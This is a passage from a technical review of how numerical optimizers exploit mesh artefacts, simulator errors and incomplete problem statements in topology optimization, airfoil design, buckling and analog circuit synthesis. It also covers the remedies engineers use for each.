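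Another approach is to store the densities at the nodes and let them vary smoothly across each cell. Neighbouring cells then share densities along their common edge, so one cannot be fully solid while the next is fully empty. *Allen–Cahn Residual-Constrained Topology Optimization via an Augmented Lagrangian Method* (2026) still uses this to suppress checkerboards. When Rahmatalla and Swan tried it, the checkerboards disappeared, but the interior of a beam on a coarse mesh of 60 by 10 cells filled with horizontal layers and isolated islands of material, which are hard to interpret as a structure. Jog and Haber's analysis had already classed this combination of elements and densities as unstable, but had not shown what the instability would look like. The layers faded as the mesh became finer, but thin bars still multiplied until Rahmatalla and Swan also limited the complexity of the design.

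The 2017 study of error estimators used an estimate of the finite-element error to guide the optimizer as it arranged a good conductor in a heat-conduction problem. Without this estimate, SIMP produced checkerboards with a large estimated error. Adding it led the optimizer to produce the tree-like branches that researchers expect in such problems.

### Limiting how fine a design can be

The remaining remedies restrict the designs available to the optimizer. Since they rule out very fine detail, they deal with mesh dependence as well as checkerboards.

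A perimeter limit caps the total length of the boundaries between solid and empty material. The program multiplies the length of each edge between two cells by the difference in their densities, then adds up the results. If a square sheet of 100 by 100 cells, each a millimetre wide, is solid in one half and empty in the other, its internal boundary is 100 millimetres long. A checkerboard with the same amount of material has 19,800 millimetres of internal boundary, so even a generous limit excludes it.

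Mathematicians have proved that the problem with a perimeter limit has a solution. Sigmund and Petersson note that engineers have to find a suitable limit by experiment, and that if they set it too low there may be no acceptable design. The limit also applies to the structure as a whole, so the optimizer can keep a very thin bar in one place by using less perimeter elsewhere. The program also mismeasures diagonal edges. On a square mesh they become staircases, which it counts as 1.41 times their true length, and this favours edges parallel to the mesh.

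Limiting how quickly density can change from one cell to the next avoids the thin bars, because the limit applies everywhere. But it can add two constraints per cell, or 10,800 for the 5,400-cell beam. Sigmund and Petersson considered this too slow for practical design.

Filters achieve much the same effect at little cost. A density filter replaces the density of each cell with a weighted average over its neighbourhood before the solver computes the stiffness:

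filtered ρₖ = (sum over i of Hᵢρᵢ) / (sum over i of Hᵢ), where Hᵢ = max(0, r − distance from cell k to cell i)

The weight Hᵢ is largest for the cell itself and falls to zero at the filter radius r. If r is 1.5 cell widths, the cell itself has a weight of 1.5, its four neighbours across an edge have 0.5 each, and its four diagonal neighbours have 0.09 each. On a checkerboard, the filter changes the density of the solid cells to 0.48 and that of the empty cells to 0.52. With p = 3, the computed stiffness of the pattern drops from 0.50 to 0.13 of the solid sheet's, almost exactly that of an even grey, so the checkerboard no longer gives the optimizer an advantage.

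Bourdin proved that the problem has a solution when the stiffness depends on filtered densities, and that designs computed on successively finer meshes converge towards a solution if the filter radius stays fixed. An older method, the sensitivity filter, averages the gradients instead of the densities, so the optimizer no longer follows the exact gradient of the compliance. Sigmund and Petersson call this filter purely heuristic, but it was simple to program, needed no extra constraints and gave mesh-independent designs in practice.

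The filter radius also lets engineers add a requirement that the original problem left out, an approximate minimum width for bars. The radius sets a length below which the filter blurs out detail, and engineers can choose it to suit the machine that will make the part. *STORX* (2026), which presents an open-source program for shape and topology optimization, uses a density filter for this purpose and shows an L-shaped bracket with and without a checkerboard. It also describes newer methods based on erosion and dilation, which remove or add a layer at every surface. These methods can control both the minimum and maximum size of features and make designs less sensitive to manufacturing errors.

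Filters have drawbacks. They blur the edges of the part, but a workshop needs sharp edges, so *Towards end-to-end optimization in multimaterial 3D printing* (2026) passes the blurred densities through a steep S-shaped function that pushes them back towards 0 or 1. A larger filter radius also leaves fewer designs to choose from. When Bourdin increased the radius from 0.015 to 0.05 on the mesh of 150 by 50 cells, the compliance rose by 21 per cent, from 233 to 282. A filter may also remove useful detail. Rahmatalla and Swan designed a bridge with a 1,000-metre span without using a filter, and their design included fine members that resembled cables above the deck and struts below it.

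The radius has to be larger than the distance between neighbouring cells, or the average includes only the cell itself. This mistake still happens. In *Self-Refining Topology Optimization via an LLM-Based Multi-Agent Framework* (2026), language models set up topology optimizations, inspect the results and revise the settings. In one run, the initial radius was too small and the finished layout had a checkerboard. The checkerboard did not show up in the text log, because the search had converged normally. A model recognized the pattern in the picture and increased the radius. The paper cautions that checkerboards are a well-documented fault, and that the model's success may depend on how often such faults appear in its training data.

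### Time steps and overflowing numbers

Solvers that follow motion through time have another source of numerical error. They advance in small steps, and the simplest scheme, Euler's method, assumes that velocity and force stay constant during each step. For a weight bouncing on a spring, this assumption adds energy that doesn't exist. Each step multiplies the energy by

1 + (ω × Δt)²

where ω is the rate of oscillation in radians per second and Δt is the length of the step. If ω × Δt is 0.01, the energy grows by 1 per cent in 100 steps, which an engineer might overlook. If the weight bounces ten times as fast, the energy grows to 2.7 times its original value over the same period. Fast motion therefore gives an optimizer a supply of free energy.

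*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) describes an optimizer that exploited numerical errors in a simulator. In the 1990s, Karl Sims used an evolutionary algorithm to design the bodies and controllers of simulated swimming creatures. The simulator used Euler's method, which worked well for ordinary movements. But some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the accumulated errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. The paper collects first-hand anecdotes from researchers who use evolutionary algorithms, with the best chosen from 90 submissions, so it shows what can happen but not how often.

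Nick Cheney and colleagues met a related problem with simulated soft robots made of cells. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, on the assumption that these were more stable. The evolutionary algorithm reduced the robots to a few cells. With such long steps, the bottom cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed them out, and the repeated pushes made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground. A design variable, the number of cells, also controlled part of the numerical calculation, as in Yeh's power module, where changing a layer's thickness moved the points at which the program averaged the stress. The researchers increased the damping at the ground, raised the minimum robot size and changed the rule for choosing the time step.

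The case closest to ordinary engineering comes from Robert Feldt, who in 1997 worked on a system for stopping aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks onto a cable attached to two drums, and software varies the braking pressure on the drums. Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm to design this software, with an objective that rewarded smooth stops and low forces on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot. He expected the search to take many generations, but it produced nearly perfect controllers almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

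Feldt found no fault in the evolutionary algorithm and began to suspect the physics simulator. The controllers were creating forces too large for the computer to store, and the stored number sometimes rolled over to zero. The simulator then treated a catastrophic force as no force and gave the controller a perfect score. Lehman and colleagues call this a floating-point overflow, but standard floating-point numbers overflow to infinity while integers roll over, so the exact mechanism is unclear. The experience led Feldt to propose using evolutionary search to find software bugs.

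## Conditions left out of the problem: bumpy airfoils and structures that buckle early

The faulty designs in this section, like the thin bars in finely meshed beams, come from an incomplete problem statement, not a solver error. If the objective covers only one flight condition, or only perfectly made parts, the optimizer can sacrifice performance in all other conditions without lowering the score.

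### One bump for every lift value

In *Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization*, Drela (1998) used an optimizer to redesign the DAE-11, an airfoil he had shaped by traditional methods in 1987 for the human-powered aircraft Daedalus. On such a slow wing, the air next to the surface flows smoothly at first and then separates. The separated layer becomes turbulent and reattaches further back, trapping a pocket of nearly still air called a separation bubble. The mixing during reattachment causes drag. The bubble's position depends on the lift coefficient, which is the lift scaled by air density, speed and wing size.

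The design variables were the heights of sine waves added to the airfoil's surface, so more variables allowed finer detail. The optimizer minimized drag at a lift coefficient of 1.25. In a trial with 40 variables and no limits on the shape, the airfoil soon became too thin to build. After several more attempts, Drela fixed the angles of the leading and trailing edges, the thickness at two places, and the pitching moment, which is the airfoil's tendency to turn nose-down. The optimizer had been pushing the pitching moment to values that would have required a heavier wing.

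With these constraints in place, Drela ran the optimization with 5, 10, 20 and 40 free variables. The drag levelled off at a saving Drela gives as 13 per cent. (The exact figure is uncertain, because the two drag coefficients printed in the paper imply 16 per cent and are ten times too large for the graph beside them.) But as the number of variables grew, the range of lift over which the saving applied shrank almost to nothing. Drela says each added variable made the airfoil considerably worse in practice.

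The optimizer had added a bump that filled the separation bubble, which reduced mixing and therefore drag. At lower lift, the bubble moves and the bump is in the wrong place. The air then separates from the bump itself and forms a larger bubble than on the original airfoil. At higher lift, the air turns turbulent well ahead of the bump, friction rises quickly, and the wing soon stalls.

Drela next put several lift values into the objective, an approach called multi-point optimization. The optimizer minimizes a weighted sum of the drag at each operating point:

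objective = w₁ × drag at point 1 + w₂ × drag at point 2 + …

| Lift coefficients in the objective | Free variables needed to come close to the optimum | Bumps | Comparison with the original DAE-11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 40 | 1 | Much worse away from the sampled lift |
| 1.0 and 1.5 | 60 | 2 | Still worse in practice, but less so |
| 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6 | 90 | 6 | Slightly better at lower lift, if the bumps can be removed |

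Each bump sat where the bubble forms at one of the sampled lift values. In the six-point design, the bumps rose just far enough to touch the separated layer and let it reattach with little mixing. Halfway between two sampled values, no bump was in the right place, so the drag was higher. A plot of drag against lift therefore dipped at every sampled value.

Drela writes that even the most experienced aerodynamicist could not have foreseen the six bumps, though they make sense in retrospect. The optimizer gave what Drela calls "the demonstrably correct answer" to the problem as posed. The fault lay in the formulation, since drag at one lift value did not express what the airfoil had to do. Even the six-point design had hollows and a strongly curved trailing edge that would be hard to build with the methods used for human-powered aircraft. Fixing these would take new constraints and another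 run. Drela concludes that airfoil design is still trial and error, except that the designer now adjusts the optimization problem instead of the shape.

### A wing section without a shock

Drela's other test case was the RAE-2822, a well-known airfoil for speeds just below that of sound. Drela optimized it at Mach 0.74, or 74 per cent of the speed of sound. Air passing over the top of such an airfoil can accelerate to supersonic speed. It then usually slows down through a shock wave, an abrupt jump in pressure that adds drag.

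The first run constrained the airfoil's thickness at one point, 35 per cent of the way back from the leading edge, and cut the drag by 40 per cent. The optimizer kept that thickness but made the airfoil thinner on average across the region where an airliner's wing has its main structural box. Drela replaced the constraint with a limit on the average strain in the box under bending. The drag coefficient then fell 37 per cent, from 0.0178 to 0.0112, and the shock disappeared. But the lower surface now had a deep hollow in front of the box, which might not be practical either.

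Drela calls the saving "partially illusory". A slight bump near the middle of the upper surface removed the shock at Mach 0.74 by slowing the supersonic air gradually. But the surface ahead of the bump was flatter than before, which produced a strong shock and considerably more drag than the original airfoil at lower speeds. At higher speeds, the air accelerated past the bump into another strong shock.

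Optimizing for two Mach numbers produced an airfoil with two bumps. With four Mach numbers, from 0.68 to 0.76, the bumps remained but were much shallower. Drela judged this airfoil an attractive improvement on the RAE-2822, apart from the hollow, the thin trailing edge and the larger pitching moment. Multi-point optimization worked better here than on the DAE-11, where even six operating points left severe bumps.

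### How many operating points are enough

Based on these cases, Drela proposed that the number of operating points must grow in proportion to the number of design variables if the shape is to be smooth. More variables let the optimizer shape finer details of the surface, so the operating points must be closer together to stop it from tailoring those details to each point. Every operating point needs its own flow calculation, so a design with many variables takes a lot of computation. A limit on surface curvature would also suppress the bumps, but Drela points out that it does so by reducing the number of effective variables, and nobody knows in advance how many a good design needs. The choice of operating points and weights is also partly guesswork. From limited experience, Drela favoured sampling slightly beyond the range in which the aircraft would fly.

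Li, Huyse and Padula (2001), in *Robust Airfoil Optimization to Achieve Consistent Drag Reduction Over a Mach Range*, turned the rule into a theorem. Suppose there are m design variables and r sampled Mach numbers, with r no larger than m. The drag at each Mach number has its own gradient. If the shape is optimal for the weighted sum, the gradients cancel:

w₁ × gradient at M₁ + … + wᵣ × gradient at Mᵣ = 0

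Any one gradient is then a combination of the others, so the gradients span at most r − 1 independent directions. The shape can change in m directions, so at least one change is perpendicular to every gradient. A small step of size t along it alters the drag at the sampled Mach numbers only in proportion to t². At a Mach number outside the sample, the same step will generally alter the drag in proportion to t, and the designer can choose the sign that lowers it. For t = 0.01, the drag there falls by an amount of order 0.01, while the drag at the sampled Mach numbers changes by an amount of order 0.0001. The optimizer did not take this step because the extra Mach number was not in the objective.

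Avoiding the problem therefore takes at least m + 1 operating points. With 20 variables and four Mach numbers, the optimizer leaves at least 17 independent directions of this kind unused. The theorem still applies if the optimizer minimizes the worst drag among the sampled points instead of a weighted sum. Li and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, the two formulations have the same solutions.

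They also describe two ways to manage with fewer points. The expected-value method, which they credit to Huyse and Lewis, moves the sampled Mach numbers at random before each step so that the optimizer can't fit the shape to a fixed set. Their own profile method keeps the Mach numbers fixed. At each step, it makes the smallest change in shape that lowers drag by about the same percentage at every sampled Mach number. The size of the step is limited by a trust region, a neighbourhood of the current design within which the program relies on its gradients. The search stops when no such step brings a worthwhile reduction.

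Li and colleagues tested the methods on the NACA-0012, a symmetrical airfoil, using 20 variables and four Mach numbers between 0.70 and 0.80. They then calculated the drag at 24 Mach numbers across that range.

| Method | Smallest drag reduction | Largest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | 1.4% | 82.7% | 69.7% |
| Multi-point with fixed Mach numbers | 46.2% | 89.4% | 81.1% |
| Expected-value | 49.6% | 89.4% | 82.6% |

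The profile method produced nearly the same smooth airfoil with three, four or eight Mach numbers. The multi-point airfoil had the expected dips in drag at the four sampled values, but its drag was lower than the profile airfoil's across the whole range. Li and colleagues explain that the profile method stopped early because it could find no small step that reduced drag at every sampled Mach number, although much better airfoils existed further from that design.

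Bumps are therefore a sign of a missing condition, but a bumpy design can still outperform a smooth one. How much harm they do probably depends on the starting point. The NACA-0012 had a strong shock at these speeds, so the optimizer could remove a lot of drag at every Mach number. Drela had already shaped the DAE-11 for its task, which left little to gain except by specializing further. The dips also came late. The 25th design in the multi-point run had none, and the run ended about seven steps later. Li and colleagues used a solver without viscosity and warn that the airfoils may be somewhat unrealistic, so the comparison between methods is more useful than the percentages.

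Engineers can also add a constraint at a condition that worries them, as Kenway and Martins did for buffet. All these remedies require knowing which conditions vary. Drela and Li's team knew that lift and speed vary and could list the values. In buckling problems, the missing condition is often the shape of the part itself.

### Why the buckling loads meet

A plastic ruler pressed from both ends stays straight until the force reaches a certain level, then suddenly bows sideways. Thin-walled structures such as rocket tanks and aircraft panels can fail the same way, sometimes far more violently. *Shell Buckling* (Bushnell, 2011) explains that a thin wall is usually thousands of times stiffer under compression in its own plane than in bending, so it can store a great deal of energy with hardly any visible movement. If the wall can deform by bending instead, it releases that energy in large deflections.

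The standard calculation assumes a perfect structure and finds the loads at which a bent shape becomes possible:

K φ = −λ G φ

K describes the structure's stiffness, and G describes the effect of the stresses in it. Each solution gives a shape φ, called a buckling mode, and a load factor λ. The perfect structure would buckle into that shape when the design load is multiplied by λ. A ribbed aluminium panel might bow as a whole in one mode and buckle only in its ribs in another. The lowest load factor counts as the panel's strength.

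An optimizer that maximizes the lowest load factor tends to make several load factors equal. Suppose a panel would bow as a whole at 120 kilonewtons, but its ribs would buckle at 100. The panel's strength is 100 kilonewtons, and the extra 20 kilonewtons of resistance to bowing do not increase it. The optimizer therefore moves metal to strengthen the ribs until both loads are, say, 109 kilonewtons. Minimizing weight for a required load has the same effect, because the optimizer can remove metal that gives any one mode extra margin.

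Prabha and Kumar (2026), in *Topology optimization with buckling constraints*, developed a way to count how many modes share the same buckling load at the optimum. Their method confirmed the known result that a column clamped at both ends has two. They found three for a reinforced wall and four for a hinged plate loaded in shear. *Revisiting topology optimization with buckling constraints* (2018) also reports that modes merge during the search.

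Merging modes also cause numerical trouble, because the lowest load factor has a kink, and so no well-defined gradient, where two load factors cross. Programs therefore blend the lowest 10 to 30 load factors into one smooth function. Prabha and Kumar show that the gradient of this function is wrong if the cut-off includes only one of two equal load factors, so they choose the number of modes again at each step.

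In a 1974 article, *Dangers of Structural Optimization*, Thompson and Hunt warned that a structure whose failure loads coincide looks efficient in theory but can be unusually sensitive to small defects. If a panel bows slightly, the ribs on one side carry more compression and buckle sooner. Once the ribs buckle, the panel loses stiffness and bows further. When the two loads are far apart, one kind of deformation is still small when the other begins, so they do not reinforce each other in this way.

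### What a small imperfection costs

No real structure is perfectly straight, so it starts to bend as soon as it carries a load. For the simplest model of buckling, Bushnell gives the deflection as

w = w₀ / (P_c / P − 1)

where w₀ is the size of the initial imperfection, P the load and P_c the ideal buckling load. At half of the ideal load the deflection equals the imperfection. At 90 per cent it is 9 times as large, and at 99 per cent 99 times. A design that is meant to work just below its ideal buckling load will therefore bend a great deal, and the bending adds stress.

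How dangerous this is depends on what happens after buckling. An elastic column or flat plate can carry slightly more load as it bends further, so a small imperfection costs little. A thin cylinder squeezed along its axis, or a thin sphere under outside pressure, carries less and less as it bends. Imperfections then lower the greatest load that the structure reaches. Warner Koiter worked out by how much in a doctoral thesis of 1945. For structures that lose strength equally whichever way they buckle,

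greatest load = ideal load × (1 − S × θ₀^(2/3))

where θ₀ is the size of the imperfection and S measures the sensitivity of the structure. Because of the two-thirds power, an imperfection eight times as large causes only four times the loss. Put the other way round, even very small imperfections are costly.

Kouhia, Pajunen and Poutala (2016), in *On optimisation of structures under stability constraints*, apply the law to a column modeled as a rigid upright bar that can only tilt about a hinge at its base. A weight on top can tip the bar over, and a spring at the hinge represents the column's resistance to bending. The spring pushes back in proportion to the tilt at first, then its resistance levels off as the metal yields, or deforms permanently. The designer chooses the width b of the square column and the yield strength σ of the metal to minimize the cost, which is the yield strength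 times the volume.

What Kouhia and colleagues call naive optimization checks two limits separately. For a column of length L made of metal with Young's modulus E, these are

elastic buckling load = E × b⁴ / (4L²)

crushing load = σ × b²

The cheapest column that satisfies both limits has no margin in either. Suppose a steel column is one metre tall, with E = 210 gigapascals and a design load of 328 kilonewtons, the weight of about 33 tonnes. The naive optimum is 50 millimetres wide with a yield strength of 131 megapascals, and both limits equal the design load exactly.

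The column yields at the same load at which it buckles, so its resistance drops as it tips. If it stayed elastic, its resistance would rise slightly. For this column, S is about 24. Compression also uses some of the metal's strength, leaving less to resist bending. Kouhia and colleagues represent this by multiplying the bending strength by 1 − (load / crushing load)². Solving their equilibrium equation with and without this factor gives the following strengths.

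| Lean at the top of the column | Strength as a share of the design load, ignoring the effect of compression on bending strength | Strength with that effect included |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 62% |
| 0.1 mm | 95% | 60% |
| 1 mm | 80% | 55% |
| 5 mm | 55% | 44% |

In the middle column of the table, a lean of a tenth of a millimetre reduces the strength by 5 per cent, and a lean of one millimetre reduces it by 20 per cent. Koiter's formula gives 5 and 24 per cent. It fails for the 5-millimetre lean because it holds only for small imperfections.

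The first entry in the table's last column is 62 per cent, so in this model even a perfectly straight column falls well short of the design load. At the full design load, compression alone would use up all the metal's strength, leaving none to resist tipping. Each limit was correct by itself, but the naive problem left out how they interact.

A wider column of weaker metal costs the same and loses less of its strength when it leans. With a width of 67 millimetres and a yield strength of 74 megapascals, its elastic buckling load is 3.2 times its crushing load, so the two no longer coincide. By the same equation, a lean of one millimetre leaves this column with 79 per cent of the design load, compared with 55 per cent for the naive optimum. When Kouhia and colleagues minimized cost and sensitivity together, the result was likewise the stockiest column and the weakest metal allowed. That result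 depends on their cost formula, in which strong metal is expensive and bulk is cheap. The wider column also weighs 78 per cent more, which an aircraft designer could not accept.

### Panels and shells

Tests on real panels support the theory. For *Experiments on interactive buckling in optimized stiffened panels* (2001), Butler, Lillico and colleagues designed aluminium panels with a program that uses ideal buckling loads, then compressed five of them until they collapsed. Buckling modes interacted in every final failure. They highlight a violent and unpredictable collapse in which the whole panel and its ribs buckled together. This could happen even when the skin had buckled earlier and pushed the panel the opposite way.

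Bushnell used a program called PANDA2 to look for the lightest design for a cylinder with ribs and rings, compressed along its axis. For a perfect cylinder, the program found a 14.4-kilogram design that would buckle as a whole at close to the design load, and locally in several ways at close to that same load. Bushnell calls this design impractical, because nobody can make a perfect structure. When the cylinder was modeled as slightly out of shape, most of the program's designs weighed between 17.9 and 19.0 kilograms, or 24 to 32 per cent more.

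In these heavier designs the buckling loads were further apart, although nothing in the problem required this. One of the cylinders, if made perfectly, would buckle as a whole only at about twice the design load. By the deflection formula, an imperfect cylinder bends so much near its overall buckling load that its ribs and skin fail, so the optimizer has to keep that load well above the design load. The usual shortcut is to optimize a perfect cylinder for a much larger load. When Bushnell doubled the load, this gave a design weighing 21.2 kilograms. The shortcut adds weight without targeting the places where imperfections cause damage.

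Optimization does not always make a structure more sensitive to imperfections. In *Stability and Optimization of Structures*, Ohsaki and Ikeda (2007) agree that it often does, and they find it ironic that trying to improve performance can produce dangerous structures. But they also present a dome made of bars whose optimized version is less sensitive than an unoptimized one. They recommend checking the sensitivity of each optimized design.

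### Optimizing over random imperfections

Robust optimization puts the variation itself into the objective. Instead of scoring a design once, the program scores it under many random conditions and rewards both a good average and a small spread. Liu, Xiao and Cirak (2025), in *Bayesian buckling load optimisation for structures with geometric uncertainties*, did this for shallow domes and other structures made of bars. They distorted the geometry by random amounts of its first few buckling modes, because imperfections of those shapes typically reduce the strength most. They calculated the buckling load of each distorted structure and maximized

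a × (mean load / reference mean) − (1 − a) × (standard deviation / reference standard deviation)

where the designer chooses a between 0 and 1. The volume of material stayed fixed, and the design variables were the thicknesses of the bars.

For a star-shaped dome, they compared a design that maximized only the mean buckling load with one that also reduced the spread. The second design had 49 per cent of the first one's standard deviation, but only 65 per cent of its mean. Whether that is an improvement depends on the size of the original spread. Suppose an engineer cautiously estimates each dome's strength as the load two standard deviations below its mean. By that measure, the less variable dome is stronger only if the original standard deviation was more than about 35 per cent of the original mean. A robust objective therefore needs as much care as any other, because a poor choice of a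 can produce a dome whose buckling load is consistent but low.

In *Robust sizing optimization of stiffened panels subject to geometric imperfections*, Steltner, Kriegesmann and Pedersen avoided such a trade in most of their cases. They optimized the thickness of a curved metal panel with four ribs without increasing its mass. An ordinary optimization assumed one imperfect shape, the average of those measured on real panels. A robust one maximized the mean minus one standard deviation of a score based on the forces the panel resisted under compression. They then simulated each finished panel with 250 random imperfections. The table gives the resulting buckling loads, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

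| What the optimizer could vary | Ordinary optimization | Robust optimization |
|---|---|---|
| The thickness of every mesh cell | 143 ± 29 kN | 168 ± 13 kN |
| The thickness of 130 patches | 135 ± 24 kN | 158 ± 6 kN |
| The thickness of 70 patches in a symmetrical layout | 128 ± 20 kN | 119 ± 14 kN |

In the first two rows, the robust panels were stronger on average and more consistent. Steltner and colleagues think the ordinary optimization had stopped at a poor local optimum, and that the random imperfections smoothed away many such optima. If so, part of the gain came from a better search rather than from allowing for imperfections. In the symmetrical case, the robust optimization also stopped at a poor local optimum. The spread in buckling load narrowed, but the mean fell, and the score the optimizer was maximizing did not improve.

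The same simulations show that the result at a single condition can be misleading. The panel in the first row buckled at 170 kilonewtons at the one imperfect shape used in the ordinary optimization, but at an average of 143 over the random shapes. The robust panel with 130 patches reached 274 at that single shape but averaged only 158 over the random ones. Robust optimization also needs realistic imperfections to sample. Steltner and colleagues based theirs on measurements of eight composite panels and assumed that metal panels would be out of shape in similar ways.

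## Circuit optimizers, simulator limits and stand-in metrics

Optimizers that design analog circuits, such as amplifiers, can exploit simulator errors and missing conditions. McConaghy and Gielen (2005), in *Genetic Programming in Industrial Analog CAD*, call a design a "cheat" if it measures well but proves useless on inspection, for example because nobody could build it. They were examining genetic programming, an evolutionary method that had produced circuits good enough to patent, but that chip companies still did not use to choose a circuit's topology (its components and the connections between them).

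### Why a free choice of topology makes cheating easier

McConaghy and Gielen's example of a cheat is a circuit with too many long, narrow transistors. The current a transistor passes is roughly proportional to its width divided by its length, both of which the chip designer sets. A transistor 100 times as long as it is wide passes about a hundredth of the current of a square one. Such a transistor acts as a large resistor that uses very little power, which may be why optimizers produce so many.

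A limit on the ratio of width to length removes this cheat, but engineers have to notice the problem, add the constraint and run the search again. The next run may contain a different cheat. McConaghy (2013), in the patent *Trustworthy structural synthesis and expert knowledge extraction*, calls this process plugging "holes in goals". It is tedious and never guarantees a circuit that a company could safely send to the factory.

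Cheats are less common when engineers fix the topology and let the optimizer choose only component sizes. The search space is far smaller, and the person who drew the topology has usually protected it against problems that the objective leaves out. For example, resistor values on a chip can vary by 10 to 20 per cent between production runs, while components on the same chip typically differ by only 1 or 2 per cent. Designers therefore make an amplifier's gain depend on the ratio between two matched transistors, so that an error common to both largely cancels. If the simulation assumes exact component values, this protection doesn't improve a circuit's score, so an optimizer that invents its own topology may leave it out.

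Factories have also made and tested the standard topologies through many generations of chips, but a new topology has no such record. In 2005, the masks used to print a chip could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and if the chip failed, the engineers had to start over. Researchers who evolve circuits on reprogrammable hardware can try an odd design and keep it if it works, but chip designers can't afford to do that.

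### Where SPICE goes wrong

McConaghy and Gielen give three reasons why SPICE, the standard circuit simulator, can mislead. The first is that its transistor models did not always pass smoothly between a transistor's operating regions. In one region the transistor is practically off, in another it behaves like a resistor, and in a third, called saturation, its current hardly depends on the voltage across it, which is useful for amplifying. An optimizer could exploit an artificial kink at the boundary between regions. Such flaws are hard to remove because a model has to work for several manufacturing processes and typically needs hundreds of parameters, which engineers must be able to extract without much trouble.

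The second reason is that SPICE's successive guesses at the voltages do not always converge on a correct solution. The third is parasitics, which are electrical effects of the physical layout. The simulator's description of a circuit lists components joined by ideal wires, but on the chip, the material between two wires can act as a small capacitor that is not in the list.

Engineers can't make a circuit simulation more accurate by refining a mesh, so they keep transistors out of operating regions where they know the models are poor. They also keep each transistor in its intended region. If an amplifier's input transistor should be in saturation, for example, a sizing program can reject any design in which it is not. An open-ended search cannot use such a rule, because nobody has decided in advance what each transistor is for. To account for parasitics, engineers often size a first design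 without considering the layout, then draw the layout, add the most important parasitics to the simulation and adjust the sizes.

### Testing at the corners

The conditions in which a circuit has to work are like the operating points of an airfoil. Engineers test the circuit at corners, which are combinations of extremes of manufacturing process, supply voltage and temperature. *PPAAS* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives typical ranges of 10 per cent either side of the intended voltage and −40 to 125 °C. A chip has two kinds of transistor, and each kind may turn out fast or slow, so there are four process combinations plus a typical one. Testing these five process conditions at three voltages and three temperatures gives 45 corners.

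The industrial tools that McConaghy and Gielen describe score a circuit by its worst result at any corner. *Spicing up Genetic Netlist Generation with LLMs* (2026) instead averages the results at 17 corners, partly to avoid circuits that work only because of artefacts in SPICE's idealized models. Averaging penalizes a single failure less, so a circuit that scores 1 at 16 corners and 0 at the last still averages 0.94, although it would fail in use. Both methods make it harder for a circuit to depend on a coincidence at one voltage or temperature, but neither removes an error that SPICE makes at every corner.

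Process corners describe the extremes of transistor speed, which matter most in digital circuits. McConaghy and Gielen point out that these do not bracket the extremes of analog properties such as gain. A corner also shifts all transistors of one kind together, so it omits the small differences between neighbouring transistors. The alternative is to simulate the circuit many times with random variations. One accurate model that McConaghy and Gielen cite needs eight random variables per transistor, or hundreds for a medium-sized circuit.

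### An estimate of 152 years

McConaghy and Gielen calculated how long an open-ended search would take if it tested every candidate this thoroughly, assuming each simulation takes one minute on a 1-gigahertz computer.

| Step in the estimate | Factor | Cumulative computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate designs, at one minute each | 100 million | 190 years |
| Corners for temperature, supply and load | × 8 | 1,521 years |
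| Random samples of manufacturing variation | × 10 | 15,210 years |
| Extra time to simulate a circuit with its layout parasitics | × 10 | 152,100 years |
| Computers working in parallel | ÷ 1,000 | 152 years |

Several of these assumptions were generous. Ten random samples are few, some searches would need 10 billion candidates, and larger circuits could take 6 to 600 times as long to simulate. According to *Trustworthy Topology Synthesis* (2009), companies typically ran automated sizing on clusters of 5 to 30 processors. On 30 processors, the same search would take about 5,000 years.

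McConaghy and Gielen did not expect faster computers to solve the problem, because each new generation of chips also needs more detailed simulation. For example, modelling the electrical noise that travels through the silicon took half an hour on four processors, 120 times as much computing as their one-minute simulation.

The estimate assumes brute force, but a program does not have to simulate a bad circuit 80 times. Kim and colleagues' program first simulates a design under typical conditions and simulates the other corners only if the design passes. With this rule and a better training method, the program used simulations about four times as efficiently as existing sizing methods. McConaghy and Gielen themselves thought that better algorithms could make open-ended search practical.

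### MOJITO and its trusted building blocks

*Trustworthy Genetic Programming-Based Synthesis of Analog Circuit Topologies* (McConaghy, Palmers and colleagues, 2011) presents MOJITO, a program that restricts its search to circuits built from blocks that analog designers already trust. The simplest blocks are single components, such as a transistor or a capacitor. Others combine smaller blocks in a fixed way, and a third kind lets the optimizer choose between options, such as an amplifier with one stage or two. The optimizer also sets the sizes, but it can't wire components together in any other way.

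A few blocks can produce many circuits because the choices multiply. If an amplifier can have any of four input circuits and any of three loads, there are 12 versions. McConaghy's patent describes about 30 blocks that give 3,528 amplifier topologies, and adding one more family of amplifiers raises the number to 101,904. Two earlier programs that also used only known circuits offered 24 and 64 topologies.

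A circuit with trusted connections can still have badly chosen sizes, so MOJITO also enforces operating regions. Its design variables include currents and voltages instead of transistor widths, which lets it check by simple arithmetic whether each transistor is in its intended region before running SPICE. It then looks up the widths in a table built from 350,000 simulated points. A new random circuit must pass this arithmetic check, then a similar check in simulation, and finally minimum performance limits. The program adjusts the circuit's sizes at each stage. The first stage typically tries 1,000 to 3,000 sets of sizes without simulation, and all three stages together usually take less than ten minutes on one computer.

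The patent compares what different approaches can do.

| Approach | New kinds of function | New structures | Trustworthy results | Enough variety | Reasonable computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended evolution | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Open-ended evolution guided by circuit knowledge | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Borderline |
| Choice among a few dozen known topologies | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
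| MOJITO | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A later version that tracks departures from known circuits | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

MOJITO's inventor made these ratings of his own system and its rivals, but he openly acknowledges its limitations. MOJITO can't design a circuit for a task that engineers have never tackled, and the basic version would miss an unfamiliar topology even if it really were better. The later version allows new structures, but it records each departure from known ones and rewards it only if performance improves, so a designer knows what to inspect.

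"Trustworthy" here also refers to a circuit's structure, and a sound structure may still have component sizes that suit only one set of conditions. *Variation-Aware Structural Synthesis of Analog Circuits* (2009) extends MOJITO to manufacturing variation by searching with several different numbers of process corners at once. One run returned 78,643 designs with different trade-offs among power, area, performance and yield (the proportion of manufactured chips that meet their specifications).

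### Sizing circuits in 2026

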